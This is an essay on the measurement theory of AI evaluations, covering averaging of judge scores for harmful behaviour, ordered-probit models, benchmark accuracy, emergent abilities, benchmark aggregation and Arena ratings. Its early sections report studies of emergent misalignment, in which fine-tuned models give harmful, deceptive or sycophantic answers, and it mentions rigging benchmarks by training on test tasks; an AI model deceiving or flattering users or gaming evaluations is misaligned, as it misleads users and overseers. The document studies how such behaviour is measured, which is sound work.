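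Even the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, the textbook example of an ordinal scale, may not be merely ordinal. Friedrich Mohs believed that its intervals were not very different from one another, except for the last, from 9 to 10. According to Larroulet Philippi, later measurements largely confirmed both points. Researchers may claim more than an order for a scale when they have evidence that limits how unequal its intervals can be. For hardness, that evidence came from measuring it in another way.

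## Graders' scores for harmful behaviour, and whether they may be averaged

Geologists could check how uneven the Mohs scale is because they had another way to measure hardness, but researchers who study harmful behaviour in language models often have only a grader's scores. The grader, either a person or another language model (called a judge), reads a transcript of what a model wrote and scores it using a rubric that describes what each score means. Researchers then average the scores or count how many transcripts fall beyond a cut-off. Unlike the count, the average depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores.

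### What the graders do

Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. Most later studies kept Betley and colleagues' scoring method, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). A judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. Researchers then take the answers that score above 50 for coherence and report the share that are misaligned, meaning that they score below 30 for alignment. For example, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, trained a model on a set of aesthetic preferences, and 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9 per cent) scored below 30 for alignment.

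Domingues and colleagues keep the cut-offs but replace the single question about alignment with rubrics for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On each rubric, 0 is the strongest form of the behaviour, 50 a partial case and 100 full alignment. These descriptions help two graders give the same scores, but they don't show that a partial case is halfway in harmfulness between the two ends.

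Separate rubrics also show differences between models that a single misalignment rate hides. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 datasets each, and compared pairs of the resulting models that had identical misalignment rates on Betley's eight questions. They measured the change in each behaviour on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible rate). In the median pair, the largest difference in any one behaviour was 0.28.

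Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released an auditing tool called Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher describes a scenario in plain language, an auditor model acts it out in a conversation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript on several dimensions. An illustration from Anthropic shows three transcripts scored from 0.0 to 1.0 for concerning behaviour, sycophancy and deception. Anthropic reported testing 14 models on 111 scenarios, and *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version, lists more than 170 scenarios. According to *Petri*, a third-party summary, three models from different companies scored each transcript when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, and the published figures are averages over all conversations and all three scorers.

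### When recoding can reverse two averages

Suppose a rubric has four categories, from 1 (harmless) to 4 (most harmful). System A's three transcripts score 3, 3 and 3, and system B's score 1, 3 and 4. If the rubric only puts transcripts in order, its designers could just as well have labelled the top category 10 instead of 4.

| Labels for the four categories | Mean for A | Mean for B | Higher mean |
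|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2.67 | A |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 3 | 4.67 | B |

To see when this can happen, let g(k) be the number assigned to category k, and let S(k) be the share of a system's transcripts in category k or higher. Every transcript contributes at least g(1) to the mean. Those in category 2 or higher also contribute the step from g(1) to g(2), and so on up the scale. So

mean = g(1) + [g(2) − g(1)] S(2) + [g(3) − g(2)] S(3) + [g(4) − g(3)] S(4).

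Every step in square brackets is positive, so if one system's S(k) is at least as large as another's for every k, and larger for at least one, its mean is higher under every increasing recoding. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. For example, a system with scores of 3, 3 and 4 dominates B. If two systems have different distributions and neither dominates, each has the larger S(k) for some k, and each has the higher mean under a recoding that makes the step into that category large enough.

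In *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, Hand (1996) derives dominance from the assumption that every recoding gives the same order of means. He adds that dominance does not imply the same order under every recoding. The formula shows that it does whenever the shares and the means come from the same set of scores, so he could be right only about samples drawn from two populations, one of which dominates the other.

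Neither A nor B dominates. A has the larger share in category 3 or higher (all of its transcripts against two thirds of B's), while B has the larger share in category 4 (one third against none). Subtracting their means leaves

mean of A − mean of B = ⅓ {[g(3) − g(1)] − [g(4) − g(3)]}.

A's mean is higher exactly when the gap between categories 1 and 3 is larger than the gap between categories 3 and 4. A limit on how unequal the steps are, like the one in Larroulet Philippi's example of grades, can settle whether it is. If no step between neighbouring categories is at least twice as large as any other, A's mean is higher.

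Hand describes a practical way to check this, which he considered for a clinical trial with the response categories none, mild, moderate and severe. A researcher sets the two extreme categories at 0 and 1 and tries every position for the two in between. For A and B, the check shows that A has the higher mean whenever category 3 lies more than halfway from harmless to most harmful. Readers who know the rubric could then judge whether it does.

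### Counting transcripts beyond a cut-off

Recoding does not change the share of transcripts in a fixed category or higher. If the label 4 becomes 10, a cut-off at 4 becomes a cut-off at 10 and counts the same transcripts. But the choice of cut-off can determine which system looks worse. A looks worse with a cut-off at category 3, and B looks worse with a cut-off at category 4. One system dominates another when no cut-off favours the other, so a report that gives the share at every cut-off lets readers check for dominance. Domingues and colleagues partly do this by recomputing their ranking of models with alignment cut-offs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50.

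Recoding the scores can still change the share of answers that Domingues and colleagues count as misaligned, because each answer's score is already an average. The judge is a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Domingues and colleagues multiply each possible score by its probability and add the results, instead of taking the one number the judge writes. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of one half to a score of 20 and one half to 45. The answer gets 32.5, which is above the cut-off of 30. If a recoding left 20 and 30 alone but moved 45 to 35, the answer would get 27.5 and count as misaligned. Researchers could avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all scores below 30, because that total stays the same under any recoding that keeps the scores in order.

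They also avoid treating their two judges' raw scores as comparable. They compute the change in each model's misalignment rate separately for each judge and average only the changes. The size of a change still depends on their choice to divide each rise in a rate by the largest rise possible. By this measure, a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 (0.4 of the possible rise) is larger than a rise from 0 to 0.3, although the plain difference is smaller. They publish the plain differences too, so a reader can check which conclusions depend on the division.

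Another option is to compare only the ranks of the scores, as rank tests do, according to *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021). One could measure how often a random transcript from one system scores higher than a random transcript from another. Recoding the scores cannot change the result, but the results may not put the systems in order. If three transcripts from each system are scored on a ten-point rubric, the first system might score 2, 4 and 9, the second 1, 6 and 8, and the third 3, 5 and 7. The first then outscores the second in five of the nine possible pairings, the second outscores the third in five, and the third outscores the first in five.

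### The dispute over permissible statistics

*Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) describes a rule that Stevens based on his scale types in 1951, that researchers should use only statistics whose meaning is unchanged by the scale's admissible transformations. An ordinal scale permits medians and percentiles, but means and standard deviations require an interval scale. Under this rule, nobody should average harm scores until someone has shown that the intervals between them are equal. Stevens admitted, however, that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal, and said that the fruitful results of averaging them gave the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction".

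Frederic Lord, of the Educational Testing Service, answered with a parable, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A retired professor, who taught his students never to average test scores, sells shirt numbers to football players from a machine. The freshmen complain that theirs are too low. A statistician averages all the numbers that were put in the machine and gets 54.3, with a standard deviation of 16. The freshmen's 1,600 numbers average 50.3, a quarter of a standard deviation lower. He multiplies that quarter by the square root of 1,600 and finds that their average is ten standard errors below the mean. By a theorem that holds for any distribution, a random sample would deviate this much less than one time in 100. The professor protests that nobody can multiply shirt numbers, and the statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from".

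Lord is right about the freshmen's question, which was whether someone had tampered with the machine. If their numbers were a random sample, their average should be close to the machine's average under any coding, so a large discrepancy under one coding is enough to cast doubt on the sample's randomness. The same reasoning applies to harm scores. A gap between two systems' mean scores that is too large to be due to chance is good evidence that the systems behave differently on that rubric, even if the rubric is only ordinal. It does not show which system is more harmful, because another coding might reverse the gap. That second question has no counterpart for Lord's players, because a shirt number does not stand for an amount of anything.

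Velleman and Wilkinson object to using scale types to choose statistical methods in advance. They argue that the scale type of a number depends on the question and on what else one knows. In their example, guests at a reception received numbered raffle tickets as they arrived, and the winning number was 126. One guest used the number as a label when she compared it with her own ticket, then as a count when she remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. Velleman and Wilkinson also argue that a researcher who rules out some calculations from the start may miss a real pattern.

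This is a good argument against forbidding calculations, and a researcher can safely compute a mean harm score to see whether anything stands out. But Stevens's question still applies to any conclusion drawn from the mean. Velleman and Wilkinson advise researchers who have reached a conclusion to check whether the data can reasonably be expected to support the type of scale it requires. Someone who concludes from the means of 3 and 2.67 that A is more harmful than B would have to give a reason for thinking that the gap from 1 to 3 exceeds the gap from 3 to 4.

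Hand explains the disagreement by distinguishing two theories of measurement. The invariance principle belongs to the representational theory, in which numbers stand for relations among objects. In the operational theory, the procedure defines what is measured, so there are no other numberings to consider. Suppose ten reference rocks are numbered 1 to 10, and a new rock gets the number of the softest reference rock that is harder than it. The average for a batch of rocks is then a definite quantity that another laboratory can reproduce. It may also help predict the averages of other batches, but it does not show that one batch has more hardness on average than another.

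Velleman and Wilkinson cite an example that seems to be a problem even for interval scales, in which comparing the same journeys by mean speed and by mean duration gives different results. Suppose two drivers cover 9 kilometres at 1 and 9 km/h, and two others cover the same distance at 4 km/h each. The first pair has the higher mean speed (5 km/h against 4) but also the longer mean duration (5 hours against 2.25). Hand replies that speed and duration are different attributes, and that each comparison is correct for its own attribute. Anyone who treats both as measures of a third attribute, such as quickness, knows only how the journeys rank on it and should not compare means.

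A mean judge score for deception is in the same position. It is a reproducible fact about a named judge, rubric and set of scenarios, and it would be more useful if someone showed that it predicted something else, such as how often users later report being deceived. Claims about average deceptiveness need evidence about how far apart the scores are in deceptiveness. Sometimes the purpose of the measurement determines the spacing. In Hand's example of a trial of two diets for calves, the right comparison is of mean weight, not mean log weight, because farmers sell by the kilogram. If a company decided how much each category of harmful answer would cost it, average cost would be just as well defined. But the spacing would then depend on that company's decision about costs, and a company with different costs could rank the same two systems in the opposite order.

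### How language-model judges space their scores

An AI judge's score for an answer can depend on the range the prompt asks for, even after all scores are converted to a 0–100 scale. This would not happen if the judge formed one opinion of the answer and translated it evenly into each range. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the model GPT-5-mini scored the same answers on 13 ranges, with the rest of the prompt fixed. After conversion, 14.2 per cent of scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on a 0–5 scale, and 5.7 per cent by more than 20. On one test of answer quality, the average converted score was 97.4 with the 0–5 scale and 89.9 with a range from 0.74 to 1.48.

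Some of the disagreement between individual scores may be chance. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges scored each answer ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one. But chance would not easily explain a 7.5-point drop in an average over 500 answers. The effect was also larger on tasks that call for more discretion. About 20 per cent of scores moved by more than 10 points on tests of writing, conversation and following instructions, compared with 12 per cent on mathematics, science and coding questions with checkable answers. Kim and colleagues did not test harm rubrics, but grading for harm also calls for discretion.

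*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares the scores that several language models and human graders gave 977 essays, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe averaged 189 points below. On average, the models gave the weakest fifth of essays 62 points more than the human graders did and the strongest fifth 216 points less, which narrowed the gap between those two groups of essays by 278 points.

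A judge can differ from human graders in severity, or compress their scores, and still have equal intervals. Adding a constant to every human score changes the zero, and shrinking every gap by the same factor changes the unit, but an interval scale allows both changes. Part of the compression may also come from noise in the human scores. If the weakest fifth means the essays with the lowest human scores, it will include some that the human graders happened to underrate, and another grader would tend to score those higher. Because of these differences between judges, however, a system scored by one judge can't be compared directly with a system scored by another.

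Judges may also leave parts of a scale unused. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the example of two judges on a five-point scale, one using all five scores and the other only 3, 4 and 5. A designer might then choose the range on which judges agree best with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 and found the best agreement on 0–5. Choosing a scale this way helps make scores reproducible, but a person and a judge could agree on every score and still both be using unequal steps.

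### Ordered-probit models

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, argue that treating ordinal ratings as evenly spaced numbers can create false effects, hide real ones and reverse the order of two groups. According to *Ordinal Models*, they surveyed 68 psychology articles that analysed ordinal data and found that all of them treated it this way. When they compared ratings of two films, the usual analysis and an ordered-probit model strongly supported opposite conclusions, and the ordered-probit model fitted the ratings much better.

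Applied to harm scores, an ordered-probit model supposes that each transcript has some unobserved amount of harmfulness on a continuous scale. Within each system, these amounts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell-shaped curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ < τ₃ divide the scale into the four categories of the rubric, and they can have any spacing. The model then gives

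P(score ≤ k) = Φ((τₖ − μ) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A researcher estimates one set of thresholds for all systems, and a separate μ and σ for each. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on fitting models of this kind with free software.

The intervals come from the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose 50 per cent of a system's transcripts are in category 1, 84.1 per cent in category 2 or below, and 97.7 per cent in category 3 or below. A normal curve fits these shares exactly with thresholds at 0, 1 and 2 standard deviations above the mean, so categories 2 and 3 are equally wide. The logistic curve, also bell-shaped but with slightly heavier tails, fits them exactly too, but its thresholds are at about 0, 1.67 and 3.76 in the curve's own units, which makes category 3 a quarter wider than category 2.

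The assumption can also decide which system has the higher mean. In the next table, the thresholds are at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5.

| System | μ | σ | Share scoring 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 3 | 69% | 11% | 8% | 12% | 1.63 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 0.1% | 0% | 1.16 |

C has the higher mean score, but D has the higher μ, so by Liddell and Kruschke's standard averaging the scores reverses the true order. Yet C has the larger share of transcripts above every cut-off. It therefore dominates D, and no recoding of the four categories that keeps their order would give D the higher mean. The model puts D ahead only because it spreads much of C's curve far below the lowest threshold, where every transcript scores 1 and the grader records no differences. Someone worried about serious harm would also care more about the 12 per cent of C's transcripts in the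 top category than about either value of μ.

However, according to simulation studies from 1966 and 1980 cited by Velleman and Wilkinson, it makes no difference to common statistical tests, for typical data, whether a scale is ordinal or interval. Velleman and Wilkinson consider the arguments in these studies somewhat ad hoc. The studies' conclusion is compatible with the errors Liddell and Kruschke describe if the hypotheses being tested differ. If two systems have the same distribution of scores, their means are equal under every coding, and a standard test on a large sample will raise false alarms at about its stated rate. If they have the same μ but different σ, their mean scores can differ, and the same test will then detect the difference given enough transcripts. Whether that is a false alarm depends on whether the researcher was asking about the scores or about μ.

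*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a related model for scores from several judges. The model uses a logistic curve, again leaves the thresholds free, and adds terms for the difficulty of each test item and the severity of each judge. This prevents a system scored by a lenient judge from ranking above a better system scored by a strict one.

With enough systems, a researcher can partly test the assumption of a normal curve. One system and four categories give three independent shares. The ordered-probit model has three free numbers once the researcher has chosen a zero and a unit, so it will fit any such shares. Ten systems give 30 independent shares for 21 free numbers, so the model could fail to fit them. If it did fit, all ten distributions would be normal on the same set of thresholds. Hand points out that everyone who chooses numbers to follow a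 normal distribution will get the same intervals, apart from the zero and the unit. But the choice is arbitrary, because the numbers are meant to represent only the order of the objects.

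## Benchmark accuracy

Many tests of AI capability are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers, which can be scored without a judge or a rubric. A model's accuracy is the share it gets right. Accuracy has a true zero because it is a count divided by the number of questions, so a model that scores 40 per cent has answered twice as many questions correctly as one that scores 20 per cent. But people who read the score usually care about the ability that the designers wrote the questions to test, and accuracy may show only how models rank on that ability.

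The spacing between scores depends on which questions the designers include. Suppose model C answers 10 of 100 questions correctly, B answers those 10 and another 10, and A answers B's 20 and another 20. The scores are 10, 20 and 40 per cent, so the gap between B and A is larger than the gap between C and B. If the designers add 100 questions that A and B can answer and C can't, the scores become 5, 60 and 70 per cent, and the gap between C and B is now the larger one. Both sets of scores are counted correctly, but the counts alone don't show which set spaces the models' abilities correctly. Item response theory is an attempt to work this out from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The choice of questions can also change the order of the models. If the designers instead added 100 questions that only B can answer, B would lead with 60 per cent and A would fall to 20.

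### Floors, ceilings and guesses

Accuracy can also fail to rank models by ability at the ends of its range. Two models that both score 0 per cent, or both score 100, may differ widely in ability. A model that has gone from 50 to 90 per cent can't gain another 40 points, so a slower rise in scores near the top doesn't show that progress has slowed. Going from 98 to 99 per cent raises accuracy by about 1 per cent but halves the number of errors, and neither figure shows how much the ability improved.

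The fewer questions a test has, the more capable a model must be to reliably score above zero. A model that can answer one question in a thousand of a certain kind has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 such questions.

Guessing moves the zero. On a test with four options per question, suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

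s = k + (1 − k)/4, and so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75.

If a model guesses at random on a four-option test whenever it doesn't know the answer, accuracies of 40 and 55 per cent correspond to knowing 20 and 40 per cent of the answers, so the second model knows twice as many. This correction has the form ax + b, so it leaves the ratios of gaps within one test unchanged. It is approximate, because a model may rule out an option without knowing the answer. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that the score from random guessing depends on the number of options, so the correction matters more when someone combines tests. An accuracy of 60 per cent corresponds to knowing 20 per cent of the answers on a two-option test and about 56 per cent on a ten-option one.

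### Emergent abilities

The scoring rule can determine where progress looks sudden. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, the scorer gives credit only if all ten match, and errors on different tokens are independent. A model that gets each token right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

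| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | First gap | Second gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per token | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Ten-token exact match | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Per-token accuracy and exact-match rate rank the models in the same order, because raising positive numbers to the tenth power preserves their order, but a different pair of models has the larger gap on each measure. The effect is stronger for weaker models. When per-token accuracy rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the exact-match rate rises from 0.001 to 0.03 to 0.35, which looks like almost no improvement followed by a jump.

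*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This worried safety researchers, because a larger model might acquire a dangerous capability without warning. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that many of the reported jumps came from the choice of metric. It assumed that a model's average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as the model grows, and showed that exact-match scoring would turn this into a sharp rise in accuracy on long answers.

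In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on the choice of metric. They gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. When answers had four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer, and performance improved smoothly. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

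Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks. Two metrics accounted for more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities on a hand-labelled list: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability and none otherwise. This figure is informative because BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways; it would prove little if most tasks used only those two metrics. They ran a more direct test on LaMDA, a family of Google models. Its jumps under the multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct answer. Finally, they produced similar jumps in image models, for example by counting only the images that a network reconstructed with an error below a cut-off.

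"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" leaves open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities. It acknowledges that token errors aren't independent, that several of the models with reported jumps were private, and that the best metric may depend on what people want. For example, someone who needs a correct sum gets little from an answer with nine of its ten digits right.

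Schaeffer and colleagues show that the steepness of a curve depends on the metric, and by the same reasoning, so does its smoothness. If accuracy and edit distance only rank models by arithmetic ability, neither curve shows whether the ability grew suddenly or gradually. But part of Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence requires only a ranking. If every model below a certain size is equally unable to do a task and every larger one is better, the curve is flat and then rises under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. The extra test questions used by Schaeffer and colleagues are therefore the best evidence against emergence in GPT-3's arithmetic, because they show that the smaller models had some ability.

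A cut-off can hide differences between models, because it isn't a strictly increasing function. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of an unobserved score that rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size. If a benchmark reports only whether this score exceeds a threshold, its result jumps from 0 to 1 at that threshold, and all models on the same side get the same result.

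Quanta Magazine reported that some scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the notion of emergence. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues found that abilities appear when a model's error on its training text falls to a threshold, and that the threshold remains when continuous metrics are used. If the weaker models all perform at chance level, this kind of claim still holds after the scores are rescaled. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. A continuous rescaling can't remove a break, so metric choice alone would not easily explain these results. However, the measures describe a model's text, not its ability at a task.

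*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reviews a different explanation, in which larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt, and training to follow instructions helps them further. On this view, a jump on an arithmetic test may not come from a change in arithmetic ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a claimed jump still appears when the metric, the prompt or the subset of data changes.

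### Averaging across benchmarks

A leaderboard that combines several benchmarks usually reports their average. Suppose model A scores 80 per cent on one benchmark and 20 on another, while model B scores 60 and 35. A has the higher average, 50 per cent to B's 47.5. If each benchmark has 100 questions, A answered 100 of the 200 correctly and B answered 95.

Suppose the best human experts score 40 per cent on the second benchmark, and an evaluator divides its scores by that ceiling. A's 20 becomes 50 and B's 35 becomes 87.5, so B leads with an average of 73.75 to A's 65. Dividing by the ceiling changes the unit of the second benchmark, which affects the ranking in the same way as weighting it two and a half times as heavily as the first.

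The geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two scores, avoids this problem. If an evaluator divides the first score x by u and the second score y by v, it becomes

√((x/u)(y/v)) = √(xy) / √(uv).

Every model's result shrinks by the same factor √(uv), so the order of the models and the ratios between their results stay the same. If the evaluator moves the zero of a benchmark, the results don't all change by the same factor. For example, if the first benchmark has two options per question, guessing earns 50 per cent, so the evaluator might subtract 50 from its scores.

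| Treatment | A's scores | B's scores | Arithmetic means (A, B) | Geometric means (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80, 20 | 60, 35 | 50, 47.5 | 40, 45.8 |
| Divide the second by 0.4 | 80, 50 | 60, 87.5 | 65, 73.75 | 63.2, 72.5 |
| Subtract 50 from the first | 30, 20 | 10, 35 | 25, 22.5 | 24.5, 18.7 |

Model A has the higher arithmetic mean both before and after the zero moves. Model B has the higher geometric mean before the move, but A has the higher one afterward. Ranking models by arithmetic mean therefore requires a reason to treat a point on one benchmark as equivalent to a point on the other, while ranking them by geometric mean requires the right zero for each benchmark.

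Energy use meets the second requirement, because zero joules means no energy. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) averages energy over seven benchmarks with the geometric mean, so that changing the number of questions in one benchmark would not affect the ranking. It uses the arithmetic mean for scores. Ranking the models by the arithmetic mean of energy gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of at least 0.985 between the two rankings.

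A single score of zero makes a geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which combines three measures, avoids this by replacing very low values with one billionth. An organisation with two perfect scores of 1 and one zero then gets 0.001. If the replacement were one thousandth, it would get 0.1. The index's documentation describes the effect on other scores as negligible, but the position of any organisation with a zero depends on the replacement value.

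*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recomputes overall scores on language benchmarks with arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. No mathematical property makes one of these means right for every purpose. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026), which concerns computer speed, argues that the choice should depend on what one wants to know. For a buyer who wants the machine that finishes a set of jobs soonest, the arithmetic mean of the running times is correct because it ranks machines by total time. Running times can be added across jobs, but it is much less clear what the sum of a mathematics score and a coding score would measure.

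### Combining ranks instead of scores

Another solution is to use only the order of the models on each benchmark. Any strictly increasing transformation of a benchmark's scores leaves the ranks unchanged, so evaluators don't need to agree on units or zero points. In an experiment with synthetic scores, *What are the best systems?* (2022) found that doubling the scores on one task greatly changed a ranking based on mean scores but had no effect on one based on the systems' ranks on each task. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) averages ranks because its image tasks use metrics with incompatible scales, some measuring error and others success.

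A common way to combine results across tasks is the mean win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over the tasks. Its main weakness is that the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks, in which a fourth model, S, is added to models P, Q and R.

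| Number of tasks | Order without S | Order with S |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Without S, P and Q tie for first place with 10 comparisons won each. With S, Q leads with 19 wins to P's 16 (the paper incorrectly gives 17 for P, but this doesn't affect the order). Adding S doesn't change how P, Q and R rank relative to each other on any task, and P still beats Q on six of the nine tasks.

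This is an instance of a theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved about voting in 1950. Zhang and Hardt treat the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. Suppose a rule turns any possible set of task rankings into an overall ranking of three or more models, puts one model above another whenever every task does, and doesn't let any single task always determine the result. Arrow's theorem implies that such a rule can't also make the order of two models depend only on how the tasks rank those two. Comparing models by majority satisfies this last condition, but in the example P beats Q on six tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five, so these comparisons don't produce an overall ranking.

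Zhang and Hardt then measured how unstable real leaderboards are. For seven leaderboards that average scores, they imagined replacing some of the correct answers on each task with random ones. This moves every score on the task towards the guessing level, which changes only that task's zero and unit. They searched for the amounts of replacement that changed the overall ranking most. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, with six tasks and the top 100 models, they could move one model 45 per cent of the length of the list while keeping at least half of each task's original answers. For eleven leaderboards that use win rates, they started with the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models to add. On more than half of these leaderboards, the additions could move a model at least half the length of the list.

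In both groups, leaderboards whose tasks disagreed more were less stable. When instability was measured as the share of model pairs that changed order, its correlation with task disagreement was 0.96 for averaged scores and 0.61 for win rates. If one model beats another on every task, no reweighting of the tasks can reverse their order, but if the tasks disagree, the order depends on the weights. The searches looked for the worst case, so the results show how far the rankings could move, not how far they usually do.

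Ranks also omit the size of each lead. A win by a tenth of a point counts as much as one by 30 points, so a small measurement error can change a rank. As a partial remedy, *The Benchmark Lottery* describes giving the same rank to all models whose accuracies fall in the same one-point band, though a tiny difference can still put two models in different bands.

HELM, a widely used suite of language-model benchmarks, originally used the mean win rate because its tests had different metrics. In 2025 its designers switched to the mean score for a new version, citing the win rate's dependence on which other models are compared and its sensitivity to small differences. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, found that the mean win rate was harder to rig. They calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it in first place,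 assuming that it then scored 100 per cent on those tasks. On MMLU, a test with 57 subjects, the median over 22 models was 16 subjects for the mean score and 44.5 for the mean win rate. On a set of 24 harder reasoning tasks, the medians over 4,507 models were 13 and 22 tasks. These medians describe a typical model, which may start far from first place, and a strong model may need training on far fewer tasks.

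### Systems that lead on different tests

A and B each lead on one benchmark, so whether A is more capable than B overall depends on the weight given to each. With weight w on the second benchmark, A's lead of 20 points on the first outweighs B's lead of 15 on the second when 20(1 − w) > 15w, or when w is below about 57 per cent. Without agreed weights, the scores give only a partial order, in which one model ranks above another if it does at least as well on every benchmark and better on at least one. A model that scored 55 and 18 would rank below both A and B, but neither A nor B would rank above the other.

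If one model beats another on every benchmark, adding a benchmark may end that clean sweep, but once each model leads on at least one test, no added benchmark can produce a sweep. If two models were equally likely to win each of ten unrelated benchmarks, the chance of either one winning all ten would be 1 in 512. Real benchmark results tend to be correlated, so the true chance is higher. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this correlation to estimate a single latent trait from many benchmarks.

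The problem gets worse when evaluators include qualities other than accuracy. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared older models on MMLU by accuracy, speed and output length. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three criteria, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. The researchers searched over sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

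One pattern that rules out cycles in a majority ranking is single-peakedness. It means that the models can be placed along a line so that each criterion ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. All 57 subjects had this pattern in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and criteria. In those combinations, a majority of the criteria would give a consistent order of the models in each subject. An evaluator can check for the pattern before publishing a ranking.

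Partial agreement about the weights can also settle some comparisons. If everyone accepts that the second benchmark deserves at most half the weight, A is ahead of B, whatever the exact figure. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) develops a related idea for comparing classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. Its version of stochastic dominance considers only numberings consistent with both the order of results and what researchers know about the gaps between them, so it can rank more pairs than first-order dominance can.

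A company that wants a model for a particular job can weight each kind of task by how often it comes up and how serious a failure would be. "General capability" does not specify a job, so anyone who ranks model A above model B in general capability has to justify the weights or show that A would lead under any reasonable weights.

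## Ratings from head-to-head comparisons

People can also compare two models without a benchmark, by reading an answer from each and saying which they prefer. The best-known leaderboard of this kind began as Chatbot Arena, became LMArena and took the name Arena in January 2026. A user enters a prompt, sees two answers and votes for one of them, a tie or "both bad" (Moondra, Lanka et al., 2026, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*). The user doesn't know which models wrote the answers. Arena turns the votes into a rating for each model. Because it needs no answer key, it can rate models on tasks such as creative writing.

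### From votes to ratings

The ratings come from a formula that predicts how often one model beats another. If A and B have ratings S_A and S_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two ratings are the same. It is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

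odds of A beating B = 10^((S_A − S_B)/400).

A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 100 points gives odds of 10^0.25, or 1.78 to 1, which is a 64 per cent chance of winning.

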